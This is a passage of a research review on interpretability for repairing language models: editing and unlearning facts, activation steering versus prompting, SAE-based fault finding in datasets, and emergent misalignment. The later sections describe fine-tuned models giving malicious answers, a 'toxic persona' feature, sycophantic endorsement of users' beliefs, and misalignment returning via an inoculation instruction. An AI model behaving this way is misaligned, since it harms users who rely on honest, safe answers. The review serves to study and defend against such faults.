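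They then replaced the simple vectors with optimised edits. They trained the model to prefer true answers to false ones, changing only the contributions of the selected heads. Editing the 16 probed heads this way worked about as well as training the attention output weights in every layer. Editing random heads often worked just as well, including sets that had seemed useless with the simple vectors.

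Sixteen heads might give the training enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so the researchers also tried one head at a time. Of 24 randomly chosen heads, five matched the full training, and none of those five had an accurate probe. If several unrelated heads can each control truthfulness, success at one doesn't show that truthfulness is located there.

The probed heads had looked special under the simple edits because the selection and the edit used the same information. A probe is accurate when a head's activations separate true answers from false ones, and that separation also gives a clean difference between the average activations for true and false answers. At a head with a poor probe, that difference is mostly noise. The first comparison was therefore between good edits at the probed heads and bad edits at the random ones, which gave little evidence about what the heads could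 do.

Of the 24 random heads, 19 failed to match the full training. The probed heads also kept a small advantage on a multiple-choice test that measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the answers the model generated. Wang and Veitch think that these heads may have more to do with the information stored in the model than with the text it generates. The optimised edits also add new information from training, so they may create truthful behaviour at a head that previously had nothing to do with it. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the behaviour was located there, but the probes may still have found something.

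### Editing the lookup instead of the output

Most of the evidence so far concerns methods that find components by their effect on the model's answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that these methods tend to find the wrong stage of recall. Earlier work on facts about athletes had found two stages, in which MLPs in fairly early layers look up the athlete and add the right sport to the residual stream, and later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. If an edit only blocks the extraction, the model may still retrieve the stored sport by another route when the question format changes.

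The team located the lookup stage in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For the athletes, it trained probes at each layer to predict the sport and chose the MLPs where probe accuracy rose quickly, in layers 2–7 or 2–8 depending on the model. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so the team used a form of activation patching to find the components that write the answer, then worked back to the MLPs that supply them with information.

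The researchers then fine-tuned only selected components instead of using ROME. They compared fine-tuning the lookup MLPs with fine-tuning components chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching (a faster approximation), with equal numbers of trainable weights. In one task, the model had to forget every basketball player's sport but remember other athletes' sports. The table shows how often it still answered "basketball" for those players, both in the prompt format used for training and in a multiple-choice format. It also shows the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

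| Components trained | Original format (lower is better) | Multiple choice (lower is better) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

Attribution patching would have looked perfect if the model had been tested only in the original format. But the model still got more than three quarters of the supposedly forgotten answers right when the questions were multiple choice.

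Editing the lookup MLPs also worked best when the team replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones. In multiple choice, it beat the other localisation methods by more than 40% at producing the new answer. On CounterFact, it gave the best results for multiple choice and paraphrases when the team edited all the facts together, with slightly fewer unwanted changes to similar facts. Most methods did about equally well when the team changed everybody in one sport to golf.

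Guo and colleagues also tested whether the edited models could recover the old facts. They retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested them on the other half. If an edit had erased the facts, relearning some of them should not restore the rest. The models recovered as much as 63% of the lost accuracy after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Probes could also read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits based on output effects, but much less well after edits to the lookup stage.

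This is the best case for using a mechanism to guide an edit, but the gain over using no localisation is smaller than the gain over causal tracing. Training the whole model left 19.6% of the basketball answers in multiple choice, not far above the 11.0% left by the mechanism-guided edit, though it lowered the MMLU score by nearly two points more. In the retraining test, editing the whole model or random selections was competitive with editing the lookup MLPs, and in Gemma-2-9B several of these baselines also matched it on the probes. None of the methods recovered more than 7% on CounterFact, so that test did not distinguish between them. Much of the benefit seems to come from avoiding localisation that targets the wrong stage.

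### Edits that revert

An edited model can pass the standard tests and still give the old answer with some prompts. Xie, Cao and colleagues call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025). In their example, an edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and the model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name. If the prompt first asks "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", the model goes back to Biden.

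The team put three kinds of text before the usual prompts: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question like the one about Biden. In Llama-3 8B, ROME's edits succeeded every time on the usual prompts alone, but the model returned to the old answer in 55% of cases with the summary, 62% with the repeated answer and 38% with the question. For AlphaEdit, a later method designed to better protect other facts, the rates were 73%, 68% and 35%. The rates would probably be lower for an ordinary sample of edits, because the team selected test cases that fitted its definition of superficial editing.

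Xie and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention heads in later layers, which add information about the old answer at the end of the prompt. When they disabled the most prominent of these heads after ROME edits, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57% to 36%. The probability of the new answer rose only from 16% to 21%, so the heads are part of the cause, but disabling them does not fully fix the problem. All three kinds of added text mention the old answer, so some of the effect may come from the model repeating its prompt. The researchers found that similar heads were involved when models recalled information that unlearning was supposed to have removed.

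ROME changes one MLP in an early or middle layer, but not these heads. Guo and colleagues would expect an edit at the lookup stage to be robust, and the layer ROME usually edits in such models is roughly there. An edit's position is therefore not enough by itself. Training on many facts to change and many to preserve, as Guo and colleagues did, may matter as much as the choice of layer.

### What if the location were known exactly?

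Unlearning aims to remove information altogether, so it should benefit more than editing from precise localisation. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes controlled experiments on ordinary models in which changing randomly selected regions worked as well as changing those chosen by a localisation method. Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, however, so the localisation may have been wrong.

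In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty by deciding in advance where the facts would be stored. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the personal details of invented people. Training examples containing these details could update only fixed, randomly chosen weights, with separate sets for details to be forgotten and details to be kept. The researchers could then measure whether an unlearning method changed the right weights, on a scale where 1 is perfect targeting and 0.5 is chance.

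No existing method did much better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best was SimNPO, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers without localisation. It scored 0.515, although it made the model forget the addresses very well. The researchers also gave a simple unlearning method the true location. This "oracle" scored 0.915, forgot about as well as SimNPO, and harmed the model's general abilities less.

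Boglioni and colleagues next tried to recover the information by training the models to answer questions about other invented people, then asking for each forgotten address up to 200 times. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses, but it and SimNPO were equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licences. Exact localisation can therefore make forgetting more lasting, at least when the model keeps the information in separate weights. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that separation, and they suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data might confine it to particular weights from the start.

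### Choosing weights by the effect of the change

Even a correct location may be the wrong place to intervene. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) inserted invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of weights. A localisation score identified the right set almost perfectly (AUC 0.981). The researchers then tried to make the model unlearn 36 of the facts, either by changing its original weights or by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter worked better for 35 of them. The place where a fact was stored matched the better place to intervene in only 17 cases, about what chance would give. Because the adapter was better for nearly every fact, knowing where each one was stored was almost no help in choosing between the two methods.

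Their alternative is to estimate what the planned update would do if it could change only a given group of weights:

score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / predicted unrelated change

The estimate comes from gradients, so it does not require a full unlearning run for every group. It also depends on the unlearning method. The sets of weights selected for SimNPO and for the closely related NPO shared only about a quarter of their members.

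With an added step that sometimes revised the selection during training, this approach won 19 of 20 comparisons on the Natural-TOFU dataset. Several margins were tiny, and the results came from separate sets of runs. A random selection of weights scored within 0.01 of the new method and beat seven of the nine other baselines. On some of the *LACUNA* data, the ranking of methods changed with the type of personal detail and even with the random seed.

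For changing a model's answer to a direct question, a fixed layer that has worked in trial edits is a better guide to where to edit than a trace of the individual fact. Understanding the stages of recall is more useful when the old answer must not return in another format, because developers can then target training at the stage that looks up the fact rather than the stage that outputs it. That advice rests mainly on one project, which used facts whose lookup stage had already been studied. For unlearning more generally, an estimate of an update's effect is more useful to the developer than a map of where facts are stored, but any method based on such an estimate should first have to outperform both updating randomly chosen weights and training the whole model.

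## When does a change made inside a model count as a repair?

Unlike editing a stored fact, steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can adjust its strength or apply it only to some inputs. Orgad and colleagues concede that targeted repairs of this kind are not yet fully practical. To be worth using, steering has to compete with prompting and fine-tuning, and correct mistakes without causing too many new ones.

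### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The 500 concepts for each layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from existing descriptions of SAE features. Each concept had 144 training responses, 72 that included it and 72 that did not. The test was whether each method could make the model include the concept in its answers to everyday instructions.

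A language model judged every answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a method cannot score well by making the model talk about the bridge no matter what it is asked. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept and reported scores on the other half.

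They also measured how well the methods could detect each concept in new text, including passages that used a related word in a different sense. The table shows average results.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that alters activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
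| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using the labels | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest, followed by the fine-tuning methods. SAEs scored far lower, even though the concepts came from descriptions of their own features. Wu and colleagues blame the SAEs' low scores partly on these descriptions, which often name particular words and miss more abstract ideas. ReFT-r1, which they introduced, came close to prompting in the smaller model. Prompting did much better in the larger model, scoring about 1.07, but ReFT-r1 did not.

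### Did later methods overtake prompting?

The SAEs scored poorly partly because of how their features were chosen. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model produce it, and find that few features do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the SAE scores on Gemma-2-9B. At one layer, SAEs then did better than the other activation methods in the comparison.

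Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions of SAE features with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. For several sites, steering with these features worked about as well as the LoRA baseline from *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. Their test was also easier, because they selected concepts that suited the features, and prompting scored higher on the new labels too. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and doubt it is suitable for production.

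Steering overtook prompting on this benchmark once researchers trained it to imitate prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations on the same response with and without an added instruction. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. Their method therefore learns how strongly to steer from the activation *h* itself:

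new *h* = *h* + *α* · max(0, *w*·*h* + *b*) · *z*

Here *z* is the steering direction, *w* and *b* set the strength at each token, and *α* is an overall strength that the user chooses. With this change at every layer, the method scored 1.120 on the 9B model, where prompting scored 1.075, and 0.871 on the 2B model, where prompting scored 0.731. However, the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant. Prompting was still better at making Gemma-2-9B follow formatting instructions, with 86% accuracy compared with 72% for the best steering method. Using both raised accuracy to as much as 93%.

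The *AxBench* score leaves out many possible side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models and also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Stronger steering generally brought out more of the concept but caused more side effects. No activation steering method, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, expressed the concept more than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. With prompts in other languages, the concept usually still appeared, but the answers tended to become less relevant and fluent. Prompting is therefore still the better default, and steering is mainly useful when a developer needs a stronger effect than a prompt can produce.

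### Four questions about a repair

These benchmarks measure how well a method can add a concept to an answer. A repair starts with a mistake, so there is a right answer to reach, and there are other correct answers to protect. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, studied decisions that models make before using a tool, such as a flight-search program. The model can call the tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly, or decline because it cannot help. Under Li and Li's framework, SAKIKO, an attempted repair has to pass four questions:

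1. Did the model stop making the mistake?
2. Did the right action replace it?
3. Did decisions that were already correct stay correct?
4. Is the sample large enough to support the answers?

The first two questions differ because the model has four possible actions, so it can stop taking one wrong action and take another wrong one instead. If there were only two, avoiding the wrong action would mean taking the right one.

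Li and Li's main tests concern one type of mistake, in which the model calls a tool when it should decline. A linear probe on the activations estimates whether the model is about to make this mistake. If the score is high enough, they run the request again with a steering vector added at an earlier layer. Otherwise they leave the decision alone. To make the vector, they used gradients to find, for each training example, the direction of change in the activations that would most favour declining over calling the tool, then averaged these directions. They fixed these settings before opening the test data.

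Qwen3-8B made this mistake on 87 of the 548 test requests, and the probe flagged 72 of them. Steering had no effect on 20 of the flagged mistakes. In the other 52, the model switched to a different action, which was right in 38 cases (73%) and wrong in 14. Of all 87 mistakes, including the 15 the probe missed, steering corrected only 38 (44%) and left 35 unchanged. Li and Li also calculate a "target gain", which subtracts the new mistakes from the corrections: (38 − 14)/87 = 0.276.

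The model had made 211 correct decisions before steering. The probe flagged six of them, and all six stayed correct after steering. Steering also happened to fix two mistakes of other types. Overall, correct decisions rose from 211 to 251, or from 39% to 46% of the test requests.

Li and Li did almost as well with a much simpler method, which adjusted the scores of the possible actions without changing any activations. It corrected 37 of the 87 mistakes, turned 21 into different mistakes, and made two correct decisions wrong. The differences from steering were not statistically significant. On Qwen3-4B, the simpler method corrected more mistakes than steering (44 against 37) but also made more correct decisions wrong (six against one). Li and Li had also set aside another type of mistake, on which the two methods ranked in the opposite order during development. They did not compare steering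 with prompting or fine-tuning either, so the study shows that steering can correct some of these decisions, but not that it is the best way to do so.

### How a net gain can hide damage

In an earlier test on Phi-3.5-mini, which covered three types of mistake, steering corrected 107 mistakes and broke 52 correct decisions. The net gain of 55 is a success by the usual measure. But the probe had flagged only 93 of the 264 correct decisions for steering, so steering broke 56% of the correct decisions it was applied to, compared with 20% of all correct decisions. Raising the probe's threshold, even to 0.9, did not solve the problem, because steering still broke more than half of the correct decisions that were flagged.

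Li and Li use three requests about flights to show what is lost in a net count. In each case, steering makes the model ask the user a question instead of calling the flight-search tool. If the user forgot to name the departure city, the question is the right response. If the user wants something the tool cannot look up, the model should decline, so the question replaces one mistake with another. If the request was already complete, the search was correct and the question is unnecessary. A net count scores these changes as +1, 0 and −1, so the first and third cancel out and the second is ignored.

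The table compares the four models for which Li and Li could trace individual decisions.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-9B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that changed | 52 | 64 | 27 | 153 |
| Changed to the right action | 38 | 37 | 17 | 107 |
| Changed to another wrong action | 14 | 27 | 10 | 46 |
| Share of changes that were right | 73% | 58% | 63% | 70% |
| Correct decisions touched | 6 | 50 | 11 | 93 |
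| Correct decisions broken | 0 | 1 | 1 | 52 |

### How large a sample is enough?

In the three main tests, on the Qwen3 and Gemma models, most of the changes to the models' decisions were right, but Li and Li accepted only the Qwen3-8B result as a repair. Among other conditions, they required the whole 95% confidence interval for the share of right changes to lie above 50%. The interval ran from 60% to 85% for Qwen3-8B, but it started at 46% for Qwen3-4B and 44% for Gemma. The Qwen3-4B and Gemma repairs may still work. A test would need about 245 changed decisions to have a good chance of distinguishing a true share of 58% from 50%, but only about 30 if the true share were 73%.

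There is very little evidence about how often even the accepted repair causes damage. Steering touched only six of Qwen3-8B's 211 correct decisions and broke none of them, so the true damage rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 5% with the same confidence would take at least 59 such decisions with no damage, because 0.95ⁿ first falls below 5% when *n* is 59. Li and Li's rule for accepting a repair counted damage as a share of all 211 correct decisions, including the 205 that steering never touched, a limit they acknowledge. The result is good evidence that the probe rarely flags correct decisions in this model, but weak evidence that steering is safe when it does.

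### Would any push have worked?

As a control, Li and Li repeated each of the three main tests with 59 random directions, using vectors of the same length on the same flagged requests. On Qwen3-8B, the best random direction had a target gain of 0.023, compared with 0.276 for the real direction.

If the real direction were no better than a random one, it would be just one of 60 interchangeable directions, and each would be equally likely to have the largest gain. The chance of the real one coming first would be 1/60, or about 0.017. More generally:

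*p* = (1 + number of random directions that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random directions)

With 59 random directions, *p* cannot be lower than 1/60, however large the real effect is. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B also reached 1/60, although their target gains were only 0.081 and 0.073. The *p*-value shows that the direction mattered, but judging whether it mattered enough requires the size of the gain.

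Steering a model in a random direction can also produce a net gain in correct decisions. In an earlier test on Qwen2.5-7B, the intended correction had a net gain of 79 decisions, while ten random directions averaged 25 and the best reached 50. On Mistral-7B, the intended correction gained 12 and random directions averaged 29. Of 20 random directions, 17 did at least as well as the intended one, which gives *p* = 18/21, or 0.86. Without this control, the gain of 12 could easily have been mistaken for a small repair. On Llama-3.1-8B, up to five of 20 random directions matched the intended one. The records for Mistral and Llama are less complete.

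Beating random directions does not show how the model made its mistake. Li and Li built the vector from its effect on the scores of the two actions, so it should outperform an arbitrary vector whether or not the model normally uses that direction to decide. Wang and Veitch's experiments with truthfulness raise the same problem, because optimised edits worked at heads with no apparent connection to truthfulness.

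### States that can be read but not steered

SAKIKO uses a probe to decide when to steer, but a good probe does not show where or how to steer. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes identified one type of mistake about equally well at every layer tested from 16 to 22, with an AUC of about 0.96. The effect of steering vectors made from the difference between average activations varied much more across layers, with a net gain on validation data of 13 at layer 16 and 46 a few layers later. Li and Li describe this analysis as exploratory.

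The type of vector also mattered. On Gemma-2-9B, the vector built from gradients corrected 17 mistakes, while one built from average activations changed only one decision, from one wrong action to another. The comparison was not entirely even, because Li and Li did not test an average-based vector computed at the layer where they added it.

*AxBench* shows the same gap between detection and steering across hundreds of concepts. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Using labels to choose SAE features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

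Steering with a probe's weights can fail because the weights can include corrections for things unrelated to the concept, a problem Jørgensen and Hansen note in earlier work. Suppose one entry of an activation contains the concept plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves the concept. But if a researcher steers by adding the probe's weights to the activation, half of the change goes into an entry unrelated to the concept. Steering can also fail because later layers may not use the information the probe has found.

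The gap may be smaller for well-labelled SAE features. When Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering features by their effect on the output and relied solely on how well each feature's activity matched a tag, steering became only modestly worse. Reading can therefore help find candidates for steering, but developers still need to measure how each one affects the model's decisions.

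## Do features help people find faults in data and models?

Li and Li knew which mistake they wanted to correct and had labelled examples of it, but developers often start debugging with neither. They may know only that a classifier fails on new data, or that a model sometimes gives alarming answers. A labelled probe can't help at this stage, but an SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts, and a surprising one among the most active may suggest what has gone wrong. Someone then has to check that the fault is real and that removing its cause fixes the problem.

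### Removing gender from a profession classifier

SHIFT is the best-known attempt to both find a fault and fix it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested it on short professional biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could get all the labels right by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

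1. The researchers trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations for the biased biographies.
2. They estimated how much the classifier's error would change if they set each SAE feature to zero, and kept the features with the largest effects. This left 67 features in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B.
3. They looked at the passages that most activated each feature and the words it made more likely, then judged whether it was relevant to the profession. They rejected 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features. Some of these promoted words associated with women in biographies of women.
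4. They set the rejected features to zero.
5. They retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies, using the altered activations.

The table shows how often the classifier's output matched each person's profession and gender in the test data. A classifier that ignored gender would match the person's gender about 50% of the time.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
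|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 90.2% | 50.1% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

The original classifiers were mostly detecting gender. SHIFT nearly eliminated this problem, and after retraining, the classifiers matched those trained on balanced data. Of the four groups, accuracy rose most for the one where it had been lowest, from 24.4% to 89.0% in Pythia and from 18.2% to 92.9% in Gemma. SHIFT also beat the concept bottleneck, a classifier whose only inputs are how closely an activation matches each concept in a list.

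The researchers' judgements about the features were good. When they used the balanced labels instead of their own judgement to choose which features to remove, profession accuracy before retraining was the same for Pythia and about five points higher for Gemma. They gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

The comparison did not include deleting gendered words from the biographies, a simpler method that later matched SHIFT. Word deletion wouldn't work for a cue that isn't tied to particular words, but nobody has shown that SHIFT would. Marks therefore worries that SHIFT may be only an elaborate form of word deletion, since no one has yet found a task where SHIFT succeeds and word deletion fails.

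The result is also weak evidence that features help people find unknown faults. Word deletion requires someone to know that gender is the problem, and SHIFT is meant to work without that knowledge. But the people judging the features had built the biased dataset, and anyone who read a few dozen of the biographies would probably have noticed the pattern. In a better test, the dataset would contain a cue that readers tend to miss, and the people judging the features wouldn't know what it was.

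### Finding faults in datasets

Smith and colleagues found a fault of this kind while preparing their experiment on harmful requests. One of the features that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. The formatting differed in other ways too, such as prompts that ended in brackets, so the team standardised it before training its probes.

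The team is not sure it would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, although reading the prompts might have revealed them. It presumes the probes would otherwise have learned these cues and done worse on new data, but it reports no before-and-after comparison. Since the fault was in the data, a developer could use an SAE from a small open model to look for similar faults before training a larger model.

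Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find two more faults, then tried to find the same faults without SAEs. The first was in CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences it fired on that were labelled grammatical were actually ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label 25% of the time. Logistic regression on the raw activations also picked out mislabelled sentences. The SAE feature was more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences where the vote differed from the label, perhaps because logistic regression had learned some of the errors in its training labels.

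The second dataset contained text written by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI-written samples were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. To find this without an SAE, the researchers ran their logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

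These comparisons show that simpler methods can expose the same faults, but the researchers already knew what the faults were when they tried those methods. Punctuation, for example, is easier to recognise as a cue after an SAE has revealed it. Kantamneni and colleagues note that an SAE can also separate several independent cues, whereas a single classifier combines them into one score.

### Correlations that nobody thought to look for

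A language model that reads the data and reports anything odd is a more natural rival for this kind of search. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared this approach with an SAE that had about 61,500 labelled features. They ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which features were active anywhere in it, and looked for pairs of features that occurred together unusually often. Their measure was normalised pointwise mutual information:

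NPMI = log[*p*(*i*, *j*) / (*p*(*i*) *p*(*j*))] / −log *p*(*i*, *j*)

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of documents containing feature *i*, and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share containing both. The score is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. For example, if each feature appears in 1% of documents and both appear in 0.8%, the score is log 80 / log 125, or about 0.91. The researchers ignored pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet", because those would be expected to occur together.

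Researchers tested an SAE method and a language model by hiding ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. The hidden texts contained odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis or the rules of baseball explained in slang. The SAE method found the combinations, while the language model found them only some of the time and gave different answers when the researchers shuffled the documents.

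They then examined 10,000 of the examples used to train Tülu 3, an open model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a "hope" feature in the responses, which reflected the sentence "I hope it is correct" at the end of many answers. The language model had missed this pattern. On new prompts, Tülu 3 had learned to produce the sentence, especially for problems that had several parts and involved a character, and even for some coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained differently, never produced it.

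This is one of the better cases for features, because the researchers found an unexpected pattern, confirmed its effect on the model and ran a baseline that failed. However, the sentence always had the same wording, so a simple count of repeated phrases might have found it too. The researchers also did not retrain the model without the pattern. Tülu's developers may not consider the pattern a fault, since they had asked for the sentence when they generated the data.

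In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found faults in the same model without looking inside it. They studied habits that models pick up from accidental patterns in their training data. For example, when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it responded that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

Their first tool, SURF, starts with a description of a type of failure, such as contradicting the user without reason. In each round, a language model writes 360 prompts from random combinations of attributes, such as being in Russian or containing technical content. Another model scores the answers, and the attributes of the most successful prompts become more likely in the next round. For Tülu 3, 85% of the final 75 outputs contained an unjustified contradiction. A second tool, TURF, searches the training data for patterns that could explain a failure.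 Removing or rebalancing the suspect data reduced the failures, so this project came closer to a repair than the SAE study.

Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same faults. SURF needs a description of the failure, whereas the SAE search can start from the data alone. But SURF works on closed models and finds only patterns that affect a model's answers, while many correlations in a dataset may have no effect on them.

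### Tracing misaligned answers to features

Features have also helped explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice. A model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

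To find out why, this OpenAI team compared the activity of 2.1 million SAE features before and after fine-tuning. It then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. Ten had especially strong effects. Steering with them made the original model give bad answers, and steering the opposite way made the misaligned models give fewer. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several others involved sarcasm. The team suggests that GPT-4o learned such characters from ordinary text, and that training on bad advice strengthens these characters because they make bad advice more likely.

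OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature associated with the model's usual clear and practical style, whose activity fell more than any other feature's in misaligned models. Restoring the feature's activity by steering brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models.

Comparing two models has drawbacks. A developer may not have a well-behaved version to compare with, and the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the bad answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead used a single model that gave both good and bad answers to the same prompts. For each feature they estimated how much harder an answer would be for the model to produce if the feature fell to its average level:

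attribution = −(*g*·*d*) × ((*a* − *ā*)·*d*)

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *a* is the activation, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. The loss is lower when the answer is more likely. If *g*·*d* is −0.2, strengthening the feature makes the answer more likely. If the feature is also 3 units above average, its attribution is 0.6, so returning it to average would raise the loss by about 0.6. A feature that is not active in the prompt scores zero, even if strengthening it would have a large effect. The researchers then subtracted the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one.

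They tried this on 35 pairs of answers from a model with emergent misalignment, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, the 100 features with the highest scores included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 whose activity differed most between two models. The same feature ranked first both times. It was associated with provocative, extreme language, and steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. Few people would have guessed from reading the answers that the two faults might be connected. But the comparison was only with another way of choosing SAE features, so it doesn't show whether SAEs are better than simpler tools for this job.

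In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) read descriptions of the features that had changed most in each of four open models and chose about 30 per model. As a control in three of the models, they also steered with 50 features picked at random from the same group. At strengths that kept answers coherent, the random features caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the chosen ones. Only a fifth of the chosen features worked, but the descriptions clearly helped people find those that did.

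Steering also reduced misalignment in models trained on bad medical advice. Steering a different feature in each model cut the rate from 22.9% to 1.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.5% to 1.3% in Gemma 2 9B. Models trained on bad security advice were harder to correct. The features that caused the most misalignment in an aligned model were not always effective at removing it from a misaligned one.

Vetter and colleagues then looked for the source of these features by searching a million web documents for those that activated them most. They found stories about villains and texts about domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When a language model turned the same material into questions and answers, misalignment reached 10.4%, with few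 incoherent answers. The rate was 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. Both the content and the form of the training text therefore affected misalignment. The researchers could not afford to test whether filtering such documents out of the original training data would prevent the fault.

### Repairs that need no features

Ordinary fine-tuning easily reverses emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on the same amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, though with longer training the model still wrote insecure code more often than one retrained on secure code. Steering with the assistant feature also works well, but a developer who can retrain the model has little need for it.

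Developers can also try to prevent the fault during training. One way is to mix ordinary examples into the harmful ones. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that mixing in larger amounts always reduced misalignment in its experiments, but made the model's answers less coherent. Another way is inoculation prompting, which *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls the leading defence. The developer adds to the training examples an instruction to behave badly, so the model associates the bad behaviour with that instruction. Misalignment can return if someone later uses the instruction or a paraphrase of it.

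Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Vetter and colleagues list among the proposed defences, uses interpretability for the same purpose. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues developed the method. They find directions that represent unwanted concepts and remove them from the activations while the model trains. Like SHIFT, the method leaves the training data unchanged. They report that it reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on.

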